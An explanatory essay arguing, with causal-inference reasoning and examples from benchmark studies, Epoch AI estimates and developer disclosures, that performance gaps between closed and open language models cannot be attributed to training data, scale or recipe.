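# Why comparisons between closed and open AI models cannot attribute performance gaps to data, scale or training recipe

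## Closed models, open models and the gap between them

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Some companies sell access to their models but keep them on their own servers (closed models), while others let anyone download them (open models). Closed models score higher on most tests of ability. The scores alone cannot support the explanation researchers often give, that closed models are larger or have better training data or methods, because models from different developers differ in all of these respects at once. The companies with the highest scores also publish little about any of them.

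### Access

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights, so users can reach the model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has been open-weight since 4 November 2026. A fully open model has downloadable weights and also comes with its training data, training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are fully open.

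An outsider can count the parameters of an open-weight model and run any test on it, but cannot read the text it was trained on unless the developer has made the model fully open. These labels describe individual models rather than companies. OpenAI sells GPT-5 as a closed model but releases the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba also keeps some Qwen models closed and releases the weights of others, which has led one research team to mislabel a model.

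### What goes into a model

Two numbers describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model reads in training, D. A token is a word or a piece of one. Together they fix the training compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations the run requires, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The six comes from adding the operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists 8.1 × 10²³ for the same model. The formula holds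 for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but applies 22 billion to each token, so its N is 22 billion.

D is a count of tokens, and two developers with the same D may have chosen very different text. Training data, as a possible cause of a high score, means the developer's choice of sources and languages, how carefully the text was filtered, and the proportions in which it was mixed. The training recipe is everything a developer decides apart from scale and data, such as the architecture (how the parameters connect), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts them) and the schedule of the run. It also includes the method of post-training, in which developers train the model further after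 the main text-prediction stage, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. All of these methods need their own data, so a claim that one model had "better post-training" may be about method, data or both.

A difference of ten percentage points means more near the top of a test than in the middle, because few errors are left to remove. Researchers therefore often convert a score to its logit, the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20, and a score of 99% has odds of 99 to 1 and a logit of 4.60. Since 50% has a logit of zero, going from 90% to 99% raises the logit slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. On this scale, benchmark results rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

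### How large the gap is

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions) into one number per model. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and the average lag in time was four months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

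The same gap in points does not always correspond to the same number of months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two closed OpenAI models released more than eight months apart, also differ by about eight points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) computes lags in the simplest way, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It calculates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro as follows.

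1. Take the open-weight model's score, which is 337.
2. Look back through the publicly available closed models for the first one that scored at least as high. That was Claude Fable 5.1.
3. Count the days from that model's release to the day the open weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro this gives a lag at release of 64 days.
4. For the lag on a later date, count to that date instead. On 3 December 2026 the answer was 93 days.

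The two answers differ by 29 days because 29 days had passed and nobody had released a better open-weight model. The method also ignores how far the leading models have advanced. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December, but the lag would still have been 93 days if it had scored 340 or 500. Among other open-weight releases in Raschka's series, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

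Epoch AI's calculation works the same way but allows for error in the index scores, which are estimates. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available. They resampled their benchmark results at random many times, refitting the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag for that day was the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and the published figure of four months is the average over all days. This standard for catching up is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when they required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the earlier leader's.

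The estimated lag depends about as much on the kind of task as on the rule. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model in that area. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about 7 months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, in February 2026, and on longer exercises about as well as one released seven months earlier, in November 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, gave no lag in its summary of GLM-5.2's cyber skills but judged the model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed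 American models.

These figures all exclude unreleased models. Each lag is measured from the date a closed model became available, but the company may have had an equally good model in private for months. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for commercial, competitive or safety reasons. For this reason, and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, it expects its estimate to be too low, if anything.

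These calculations use only scores and dates. They don't include parameter counts, token counts or descriptions of the data, and for many closed models no compute figure is public. A four-month lag is therefore compatible with any account of how the leading companies got ahead.

### From a gap to a cause

Researchers who find a gap in their own results often explain it. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 23 French language understanding tasks and averaged the task scores. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 70.12%. The paper reported that closed models took the first 23 places and that the best open-weight model, which it identified as Qwen3-Max, scored 49.14%, about 21 points below GPT-5-mini.

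They rejected size as an explanation because the "mini" versions of closed models beat larger open-weight models, Grok-3-mini scored within a point of Grok-3, and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5. They concluded that proprietary training data, data quality and extensive post-training were "the determining factors, rather than raw parameter count".

This argument counts one closed model as open and three open-weight models as closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, so it is a closed model, and Beauchemin and colleagues' appendix lists "Qwen-max", the name beside the 49.14% in their results, in its table of private models. The same table includes gpt-oss-120b and two DeepSeek models, which scored between 62% and 65%, although OpenAI and DeepSeek publish their weights. With the labels corrected, the best open-weight model in the study is DeepSeek-chat at 65.20%, about 5 points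 behind the leader instead of 21, and ahead of the full-sized GPT-5 at 63.61%.

The real difference between the study's two groups is how the team ran them. It used APIs for one group and ran the other on its own three graphics cards, which could hold models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Every model in the API group scored above 49%, and no locally run model scored above 45.2%. That division is partly one of size, which the argument was meant to exclude.

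The mini models do not rule out scale as an explanation either. "Mini" is a product name, and the study does not have the parameter counts needed to compare the closed models by size. Beauchemin and colleagues also suggest that the mini models owe their strength to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If so, a small model may gain some of the benefit of the other model's scale, and its good score is not evidence that scale was unimportant. GPT-5 scored below GPT-5-mini partly because of two tasks that required copying a passage word for word. GPT-5 scored zero on one and nearly zero on the other, while GPT-5-mini earned partial credit on both.

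The study's most confident claim about data concerns Quebec French. Claude Opus 4 matched 93% of Quebec expressions to their meanings, while most open-weight models did little better than chance, though DeepSeek-chat, also an open-weight model, scored 84%. Beauchemin and colleagues called such knowledge a direct consequence of broad and diverse training data. They thought the proprietary collections, which they had not seen, probably held far more text from Quebec.

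A second paper by the same group, *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at Quebec idioms. It gave 111 models a choice of ten definitions for each of 4,633 expressions and 171 single words. Closed models averaged 83% on the expressions and 91% on the words. Open models averaged 35% and 40%, even after the team left out the weakest ones.

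The paper argues for training data mainly by elimination. Seven models with 32 billion parameters scored from 4% to 54% on the expressions, so size seemed a poor predictor of performance. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than others, and instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, added 2.3 points on average. The spread among models of equal size shows that something besides parameter count matters, but it could be the number of training tokens, the choice of text or the training recipe. The team also could not run open models of 70 billion parameters or more on its own hardware, so the weak relation between size and score among smaller models doesn't establish how much size matters in larger ones. The paper concedes that the larger size of closed models explains part of the gap.

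The results for models specialised in French provide better evidence, because the team knew something about the training text. Chocolatine and French-Alpaca had learned from English text machine-translated into standard French, and Lucie from a collection made in France. None of the French-specialised models reached the top group, which fits the data explanation well. CroissantLLM fits it less well, because its training text included some documents from Quebec, yet in the COLE results it scored 10.6% on the expressions, where guessing would give about 10%. Perhaps the Quebec share was too small, or perhaps the model itself was too small, at 1.3 billion parameters.

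Beauchemin and colleagues end their discussion of the gap more cautiously than they began it. They write that if the closed models had been trained on the dictionaries and websites from which the team drew its questions, the high scores would reflect contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data. Because the companies do not publish their data, "it is impossible for us to know". They are right, and the same uncertainty applies to the belief they stated a few lines earlier, that the real difference lies in the training data.

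Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern but suggested a different cause. In *Lost in Translation*, they tested how well 22 models that handle both images and text could judge answers in 25 languages. Each model saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. On the main set of questions, GPT-5 agreed with the reference choice 81.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B. But several open-weight models beat weaker closed models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku (56.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (40.8%). Laskar and colleagues inferred from this overlap that architecture and training strategy "could play a critical role".

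The hedge is appropriate, but the overlap doesn't support architecture as an explanation any more than it supports data or scale. It shows that open models don't always score low. Qwen3-VL-32B and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from different companies and presumably differ in nearly everything, and Anthropic has not published the size of its model. Some of the overlap may not reflect ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the team counted any reply its software could not read as wrong.

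Two other results in the paper are more direct evidence about causes because they compare models that are much more alike. Within the Qwen3-VL series, accuracy rose from 54.3% at 2 billion parameters to 68.8% at 32 billion. The team also trained the 8-billion-parameter version further on about 100,000 examples of judgements in many languages, and it gained 10 points over its best previous result, reaching roughly 72%. Both gains are close to the 12.5 points that separate GPT-5 from the best open-weight judge, so either a larger model or better-chosen training examples could account for most of that gap. We cannot tell from GPT-5's score which of them OpenAI relied on.

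## Why one gap fits several explanations

Explaining a gap by better training data or by scale means making a claim about a model that nobody has trained, so benchmark tables have no score for it. If OpenAI's data account for GPT-5's lead over an open-weight model, then the open-weight model would have scored higher with OpenAI's data and its own scale and training recipe. If scale accounts for the lead, then the open-weight model would have scored higher at GPT-5's scale with its own data and recipe.

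### The missing score

Hernán and Robins (2020) give a notation for claims of this kind in their standard textbook, *Causal Inference*. Y is what happens to a patient, and Yᵃ is what would happen under treatment a. The values of Yᵃ under different treatments are the patient's potential outcomes, and treatment has a causal effect on the patient if those values differ. In their example, Zeus dies five days after a heart transplant but would have lived without it, so the transplant has an effect on him. Hera survives her transplant and would have survived without it, so it has no effect on her.

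For each patient, doctors see the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it, but never both. The review *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains that this makes causal inference a missing data problem.

For a language model, the outcome is a test score and the treatment has three parts. Let Y(scale, data, recipe) be the score a model would get with a given scale, data and recipe, and fill each place with "closed" or "open" according to whose version the model has. The gap is then

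gap = Y(closed, closed, closed) − Y(open, open, open),

while the effect of giving the open model the closed developer's data is

effect of data = Y(open, closed, open) − Y(open, open, open).

Anyone can look up the two scores that make up the gap, but finding the score Y(open, closed, open) would take a new training run. Training runs are repeatable, apart from small differences due to chance, so a developer with both sets of data could retrain the open model on the closed model's data and compare the scores. Outsiders don't have this score because the closed developer keeps its data private.

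### A gap of 15 points

Suppose a closed model scores 80% on some test and an open model scores 65%. Their logits are 1.39 and 0.62, so the gap is 0.77 logits. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated from 809 models that ten times more training compute raises the logit by 0.79. If that slope holds for this test, the compute ratio M that would produce a gap of g logits on its own is

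M = 10^(g / 0.79).

For a gap of 0.77 logits, M is about 9.4. The closed developer may therefore have used about 9.4 times as much compute, with data and a training recipe no better than the open developer's.

A better recipe could have had the same result with no extra compute. Researchers express the value of better methods or data as a compute multiplier, the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same gain. A recipe with a multiplier of 9.4 would also have lifted the score from 65% to 80%. So would any combination of a compute ratio, a data multiplier and a recipe multiplier whose product is about 9.4. Four of them are:

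| Compute ratio | Data multiplier | Recipe multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the closed developer has the worse recipe but makes up for it with thirty times the compute. An evaluator who saw only the scores might praise the closed developer's methods, even though the open developer's are better. A different slope would change the figure of 9.4, but there would be just as many ways to divide it.

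Researchers have explained gaps of this kind differently. Beauchemin and colleagues credited data and post-training for the closed models' lead in French. *RECIPE* (2026), a paper about planning the steps of tasks shown in instructional videos, compares its own system, which uses a model with 7 billion parameters, with two closed models. It attributes the differences to scale at least as much as to method, because the closed models have roughly a hundred times as many parameters. It adds that outsiders cannot see what data went into the closed models. The explanation Beauchemin's team preferred therefore remains possible here too.

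### Identification and confounding

The 15-point gap poses an identification problem. Hernán and Robins call an effect identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if the observed data are compatible with only one value of it. If the data are compatible with several values, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't make the effect identifiable. An evaluator could test both models on a million more questions and measure the gap to three decimal places, and every row of the table would still fit the gap.

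In an illustrative study of heart transplants, 69% of the treated patients were in critical condition at the start, against 43% of the untreated. When the analyst compares patients in the same condition, transplants appear to make no difference to the risk of death. But that is the true effect only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If the transplant patients also had more of some unrecorded risk factor, the operation must have lowered their risk, and if the untreated patients had more of it, the operation must have raised the risk. The same records fit all three conclusions, so the analyst needs an assumption from outside the records to choose among them.

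Confounding arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. People who are physically fit are more likely to become firefighters and less likely to die young, so a simple comparison of death rates makes firefighting look safer than it is. Money is a similar confounder among AI developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, so a bigger budget pays for a better recipe as well as a larger model. It also pays for higher salaries, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

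When researchers have measured all the shared causes, they can remove the confounding by comparing like with like. If A = 1 marks the treated and A = 0 the untreated, and L stands for everything that needs to be held equal, then

average effect = average over L of [mean Y when A = 1, at that L − mean Y when A = 0, at that L].

To find the effect of a certain kind of training data this way, L would have to include scale and recipe. The formula also needs models of each kind at every value of L. If every model above a certain amount of compute came from a closed developer, there would be no open model to compare with at that level, even if the records were complete. Most of L is also unknown for closed models.

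### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading a cause from a gap can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. A model's score is the joint effect of its scale, data and recipe.
2. These factors differ together between developers.
3. On the closed side, outsiders mostly cannot observe them.
4. Outsiders cannot vary them either.
5. Therefore the gap between a closed and an open model does not identify how much each factor contributed.

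Outsiders could try to adjust for the factors if they could observe them, or run an experiment if they could vary them. Both the third and fourth premises are necessary to rule out these options.

Compute predicts scores well when models differ in it a thousandfold. Two leading models from rival companies may differ much less, so compute may explain little of the gap between them. In the Quebec idiom study, even models of the same size had widely different scores. Compute may still explain most of a particular gap, but showing this requires knowing how much compute each model used, which can't be determined from the scores.

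Developers with little compute sometimes do very well, which suggests that scale, data and training recipe can vary independently. A regression on many models relies on such variation, but that variation is less help in explaining the gap between a single pair. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's o1 at ten times as much, although the two models were close on some benchmarks. It calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. If the guess is right, something compensated for R1's lower compute, but it could have been data, recipe or the use of another model's outputs.

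Outsiders can estimate some of what companies withhold, especially parameters and compute, and a good estimate rules out some explanations. But it doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of the recipe, and any error in the estimate gets counted as part of their combined effect. In the 80% and 65% example, suppose an evaluator estimates the closed model's compute at a third of its true value. The missing compute accounts for 0.38 logits, or half of the gap, which the evaluator will wrongly attribute to better data or a better recipe.

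Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers could at best compare closed models as complete commercial products, and could not reliably infer why one does better than another. Open models' training data are often hidden too, so even an evaluator who obtained the closed developer's data might have nothing to compare them with.

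Outsiders cannot experiment on a closed model's training, but they can train their own models and change only the data between runs. This shows how the change affects those models. To explain a closed model's lead by the same change, they must also assume that the closed developer made a similar one and that it helped as much at the closed model's scale. The assumption about scale is doubtful for some methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), because some improvements help more in larger runs. A multiplier of 3 in a small experiment could be 10, or 1, in a run a thousand times larger.

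Even if all four premises are true, a gap can make an explanation more probable without proving it. This is the best reply to the argument, but a gap can raise the probability of two explanations equally. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a 40% probability to the closed developer having a large advantage in scale, 40% to a large advantage in data, and 20% to neither. Suppose a 15-point gap has a probability of 0.5 under either advantage and 0.1 under neither. After seeing the gap, the evaluator should raise the probability of a scale advantage to 0.20 / 0.42, or 48%. The probability of a data advantage also rises to 48%, and the probability of neither falls to 5%.

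The gap makes better data more likely as an explanation, but it makes larger scale more likely by the same amount, so the evaluator has no more reason than before to prefer one to the other. To favour data, the evaluator needs evidence that better data would predict and larger scale would not. The pattern of scores across tasks sometimes provides such evidence. *RECIPE* reports that the closed models did better on three datasets that the team had kept out of its own training than on the datasets it had trained on, while the team's models showed the reverse pattern. The closed models' pattern is consistent with contamination, as the paper says, but it could also arise if those models had trained on neither group and the three held-out datasets were easier.

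An evaluator can also use outside information to limit how much a confounder could explain. Hernán and Robins note that unmeasured confounding is not "all or nothing" and recommend asking how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. In the example, scale can explain the whole gap only if the closed model had about 9.4 times the compute. If the evaluator could show that it had at most three times as much, at least 0.39 logits of the gap would need another explanation. Anyone who rules out scale as the reason is claiming to know such a limit. Some companies outspend others on compute more than tenfold, so a ratio of 9.4 is plausible.

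### When the factors interact

Multiplying the multipliers together, as above, assumes that better data adds the same number of logits at any scale. If that is false, there is no unique way to divide the gap among data, scale and training recipe, even with full disclosure.

Even if both developers published everything and somebody trained all the missing models, the credit given to each factor could still depend on the order in which an analyst adds them. Suppose the two models differ only in scale and data, and the open model scores 40 while the closed model scores 70. The open model would score 50 with the closed developer's scale alone, 50 with the closed developer's data alone, and 70 with both. An analyst who adds scale first credits scale with 10 points and data with 20, while one who adds data first does the reverse.

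Even with full information, as in this example, data's contribution has no single value. The open developer would gain 10 points from its rival's data, while the closed developer would lose 20 points if it had to use the open developer's. If each factor is credited with the points it adds alone, the credits total 20, leaving 10 points of the gap unassigned. If each is credited with the points that would be lost by removing it, the credits total 40, which exceeds the 30-point gap.

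This interaction persists when the scale of measurement changes, though some do not. Whether one adds points or logits, the two separate gains predict a score of 60 for the model that has both, but it scores 70. This could happen if larger models retained rare facts that smaller ones lose, and so gained more from a richer collection of text. Epoch AI gives a real example of a method interacting with scale. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so companies with the most compute gain the most from it.

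*Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper about multiple sclerosis, compares interacting causes to the sides of a rectangle, whose area is not mainly due to its length or its width. Training compute similarly depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so it makes no sense to ask whether a model's total came mainly from one or the other.

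If one rectangle is twice as long and three times as wide as another, its area is six times as large. Length contributes a factor of two and width a factor of three, whichever changes first. The 80% and 65% example worked the same way. In the 40 to 70 example, each factor alone multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, but both together multiply them by 3.5 instead of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), so each factor's contribution depends on which changes first.

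Analysts who want a single division anyway often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding the factors. Here, scale adds 10 points when added first and 20 when added second, so its share is 15, and data's share is also 15. The shares always add up to the whole gap, and factors that play identical roles get equal shares. If scale alone had raised the score to 60 instead of 50, there would be no interaction, and both orders would give 20 points to scale and 10 to data.

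These properties are sensible, but they make the Shapley value a convention for sharing credit. No experiment could show that 15 is right and 10 or 20 is wrong. The value also doesn't predict what a developer would gain, because in this example, adding one factor to either model or removing one never produces a change of 15 points.

Mertens and colleagues apply the Shapley value to a somewhat different question, how to divide up the variation in scores across many models, so their result also depends on which models are in the sample. Geneticists have known this problem for decades. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. According to *Diversity and its causes*, Richard Lewontin objected to reading causes from it, arguing that the division between genes and environment depends on which genes and environments the sampled population contains.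 In the same way, if all developers trained on identical text, data would explain none of the variation in their models' scores, although none of the models could answer a question without training data.

### Where data, scale and recipe overlap

The three categories also overlap, so two researchers can agree about what a developer did and still disagree about whether to call it data, scale or recipe. Three common practices are hard to classify.

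Adding a trillion tokens of new textbooks to a model's training text changes both scale and data. It raises the token count, and training compute with it, and the model trains on material it would not have seen otherwise. Mertens and colleagues count tokens in training compute but place high-quality datasets in a developer's "secret sauce", their name for a company's lasting advantage at equal compute, so the textbooks would count in both places. A developer could instead raise the token count without adding new data by training the model on the old text again.

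The balance between parameters and tokens can also be classified in more than one way. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 35 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. If the two scored differently, a researcher who measures scale by compute alone would have to attribute the difference to something other than scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts this balance as part of the training algorithm, while a researcher who defines scale by parameters and tokens separately would count it as scale.

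Developers train models partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. This text is part of the new model's data, and the way the developer generates and selects it is part of the recipe, but its quality may depend on the scale of the model that generated it. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that extra training takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. The smaller model therefore benefits from R1's scale, but its compute figure includes almost none of it.

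A reinforcement-learning environment is a collection of tasks, such as programming problems, with software that checks the answers. The model attempts the tasks many times and learns from the results. The tasks are data, because somebody had to write them. The rule for turning successes and failures into weight changes is part of the recipe, and the attempts use compute. The usual formula for training compute can miss some of that compute, because generating an attempt takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, but the tokens aren't counted in D, the number of training tokens, if the developer discards the attempt without training on it. The three ingredients also depend on each other. For example, adding tasks or compute helps little when the other is in short supply.

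One way to avoid this problem is to describe a specific change instead of naming a category. Hernán and Robins recommend the same in medicine, where "the effect of aspirin" means little until someone specifies a dose and a period, such as 150 mg a day for five years, and what the patient would take otherwise. "Better data" could become "the same number of tokens, with the web pages in the open developer's collection replaced by the closed developer's selection". A developer could run that experiment without deciding whether to classify the result under data, scale or training recipe.

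### "Closed" is a release decision

Some studies include closed or open status among the factors that might be related to performance. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does so alongside the type of training and the architecture. This is a reasonable way to describe or predict scores, since someone who knows only that one of two models is closed should guess that the closed one is better. But a factor can predict an outcome without causing it. Hernán and Robins give the example of carrying a lighter, which predicts lung cancer even though taking lighters away would not prevent the disease.

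If DeepSeek took the weights of DeepSeek-R1 offline and sold access through an API, the same unchanged weights would still produce the answers. But if a company plans from the start to sell access, the revenue may pay for more compute and more researchers. Being closed could then raise scores indirectly, through scale, data and recipe, but this would be the effect of a business strategy over several years. In a similar example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus dies of a heart attack if he gains 20 kilograms by exercising less, but not if he gains them by eating more. Neither "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" nor "the effect of being closed" has a single value unless we specify how the change comes about.

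Companies also change their minds about release, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how they train. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, Epoch AI had listed reports that Meta had discussed dropping an open-weight Llama model for a closed one and would keep its next generation closed, followed by news that it planned to release open versions "eventually". Alibaba was moving towards closed releases at the time. Baidu had switched to an open release with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Each such decision changes whether a model counts as open or closed without changing how well it performs.

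Decisions about which models to release can create a gap by themselves. Imagine two companies that each train four models, with scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80. The closed company sells only the two best, because customers won't pay for the others. The open company releases all four. The closed models average 75 and the open ones 65, although the two companies are equally good at training. This is selection bias, which comes from looking only at the cases that passed some filter. Comparing only the best model from each company would avoid it here, since both score 80. Beauchemin and colleagues report average scores for Quebec idioms. Averages are more exposed to this bias, but the researchers reduced it somewhat by leaving out the weakest open models.

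The bias can also favor the open company. If the closed company kept its 80-point model for its own use and sold only the 70-point one, the open company would appear to be ahead. If a single company released its weaker models openly and sold its strongest, a model's score would determine whether it was open or closed. An analyst who then treated being closed as a cause of high scores would be reversing cause and effect.

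Distillation is another difficulty because it links the models being compared. The usual definition of a causal effect assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on another patient's treatment. Wang and colleagues give vaccination as an exception, since a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Statisticians call this dependence interference. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If they did, the scores of their open-weight models depend partly on how Anthropic trained Claude.

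Suppose a closed developer improves its data and its model gains 10 points. An open developer then trains on that model's answers, a method called distillation, and its own model gains 6. The gap grows by only 4 points, so an evaluator who used that change to measure the value of the new data would count only 4 of the 10 points. The benefit of distillation in practice is uncertain, but Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it is equivalent to using several times the compute.

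Interference also makes the original question ambiguous. How large the gap would be if the closed developer had used worse data depends on whether the open developer could still have learned from the stronger model's answers. If it could not, both scores would fall. Closed developers also read the papers that open developers publish and can adopt their methods, so an improvement that began in an open model may raise both models' scores and leave the gap unchanged.

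## What is disclosed about training and how outsiders estimate the rest

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the weight of each dataset in its training mix. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60%. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Anyone comparing GPT-4 with an open model therefore had to guess GPT-4's scale, data and training recipe.

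### What closed developers publish

Developers usually release a system card or model card with a new closed model. These documents deal mostly with abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers the training process in less than one. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it removed duplicates and calls the post-training "rigorous". The passage contains no parameter count, token count or compute figure. For the preceding release, Claude Fable 5, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

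OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is just as brief on training. It says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets", filtered them, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning. The safety overview gives more detail, saying that improvements in Astra's alignment, meaning how well it keeps to the limits people set for it, range from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore changed both data and recipe from one model to the next, so even a gap between two OpenAI models has more than one possible cause.

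Google's model cards are similar. The hardware paragraph in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) names Google's own TPU chips and explains in general terms why they suit large models. The card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a July 2026 model for robots, refers readers to another model's card for the architecture (Google DeepMind, 2026).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of AI developers, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added questions about data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data and compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The questions can be specific. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google scored zero on one about the five largest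 sources of usage data, from its own products and services, that it used to build the model.

### Training-data laws

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Enforcement began a year later. Providers must list the kinds of content, a size range for each, and the sources, under headings such as public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The form doesn't cover parameters or compute, which the Act requires developers to record in technical documentation for regulators. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* describes this as a two-tier system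 of disclosure.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little the public tier can reveal. For text, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges. That range would include Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, as well as models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens. If the last two had equal parameter counts, the second would have used about nine times the compute. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, 0.79 logits for each tenfold increase, that would add 0.76 logits, nearly the whole gap between 65% and 80%. The form's middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

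OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. It lists the rest by category, such as scientific content and source code, without giving proportions. It also reports paying experienced professionals to create examples of their work, and generating synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialised models, including models from third parties. The interference that distillation causes between developers can therefore affect closed models as well as open ones.

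OpenAI writes that the training text has strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, which include French. The summary gives no figure for French and does not mention Quebec. Even if every model that Beauchemin and colleagues tested had a summary like this, readers could not tell whether the closed developers had more text from Quebec than the open ones.

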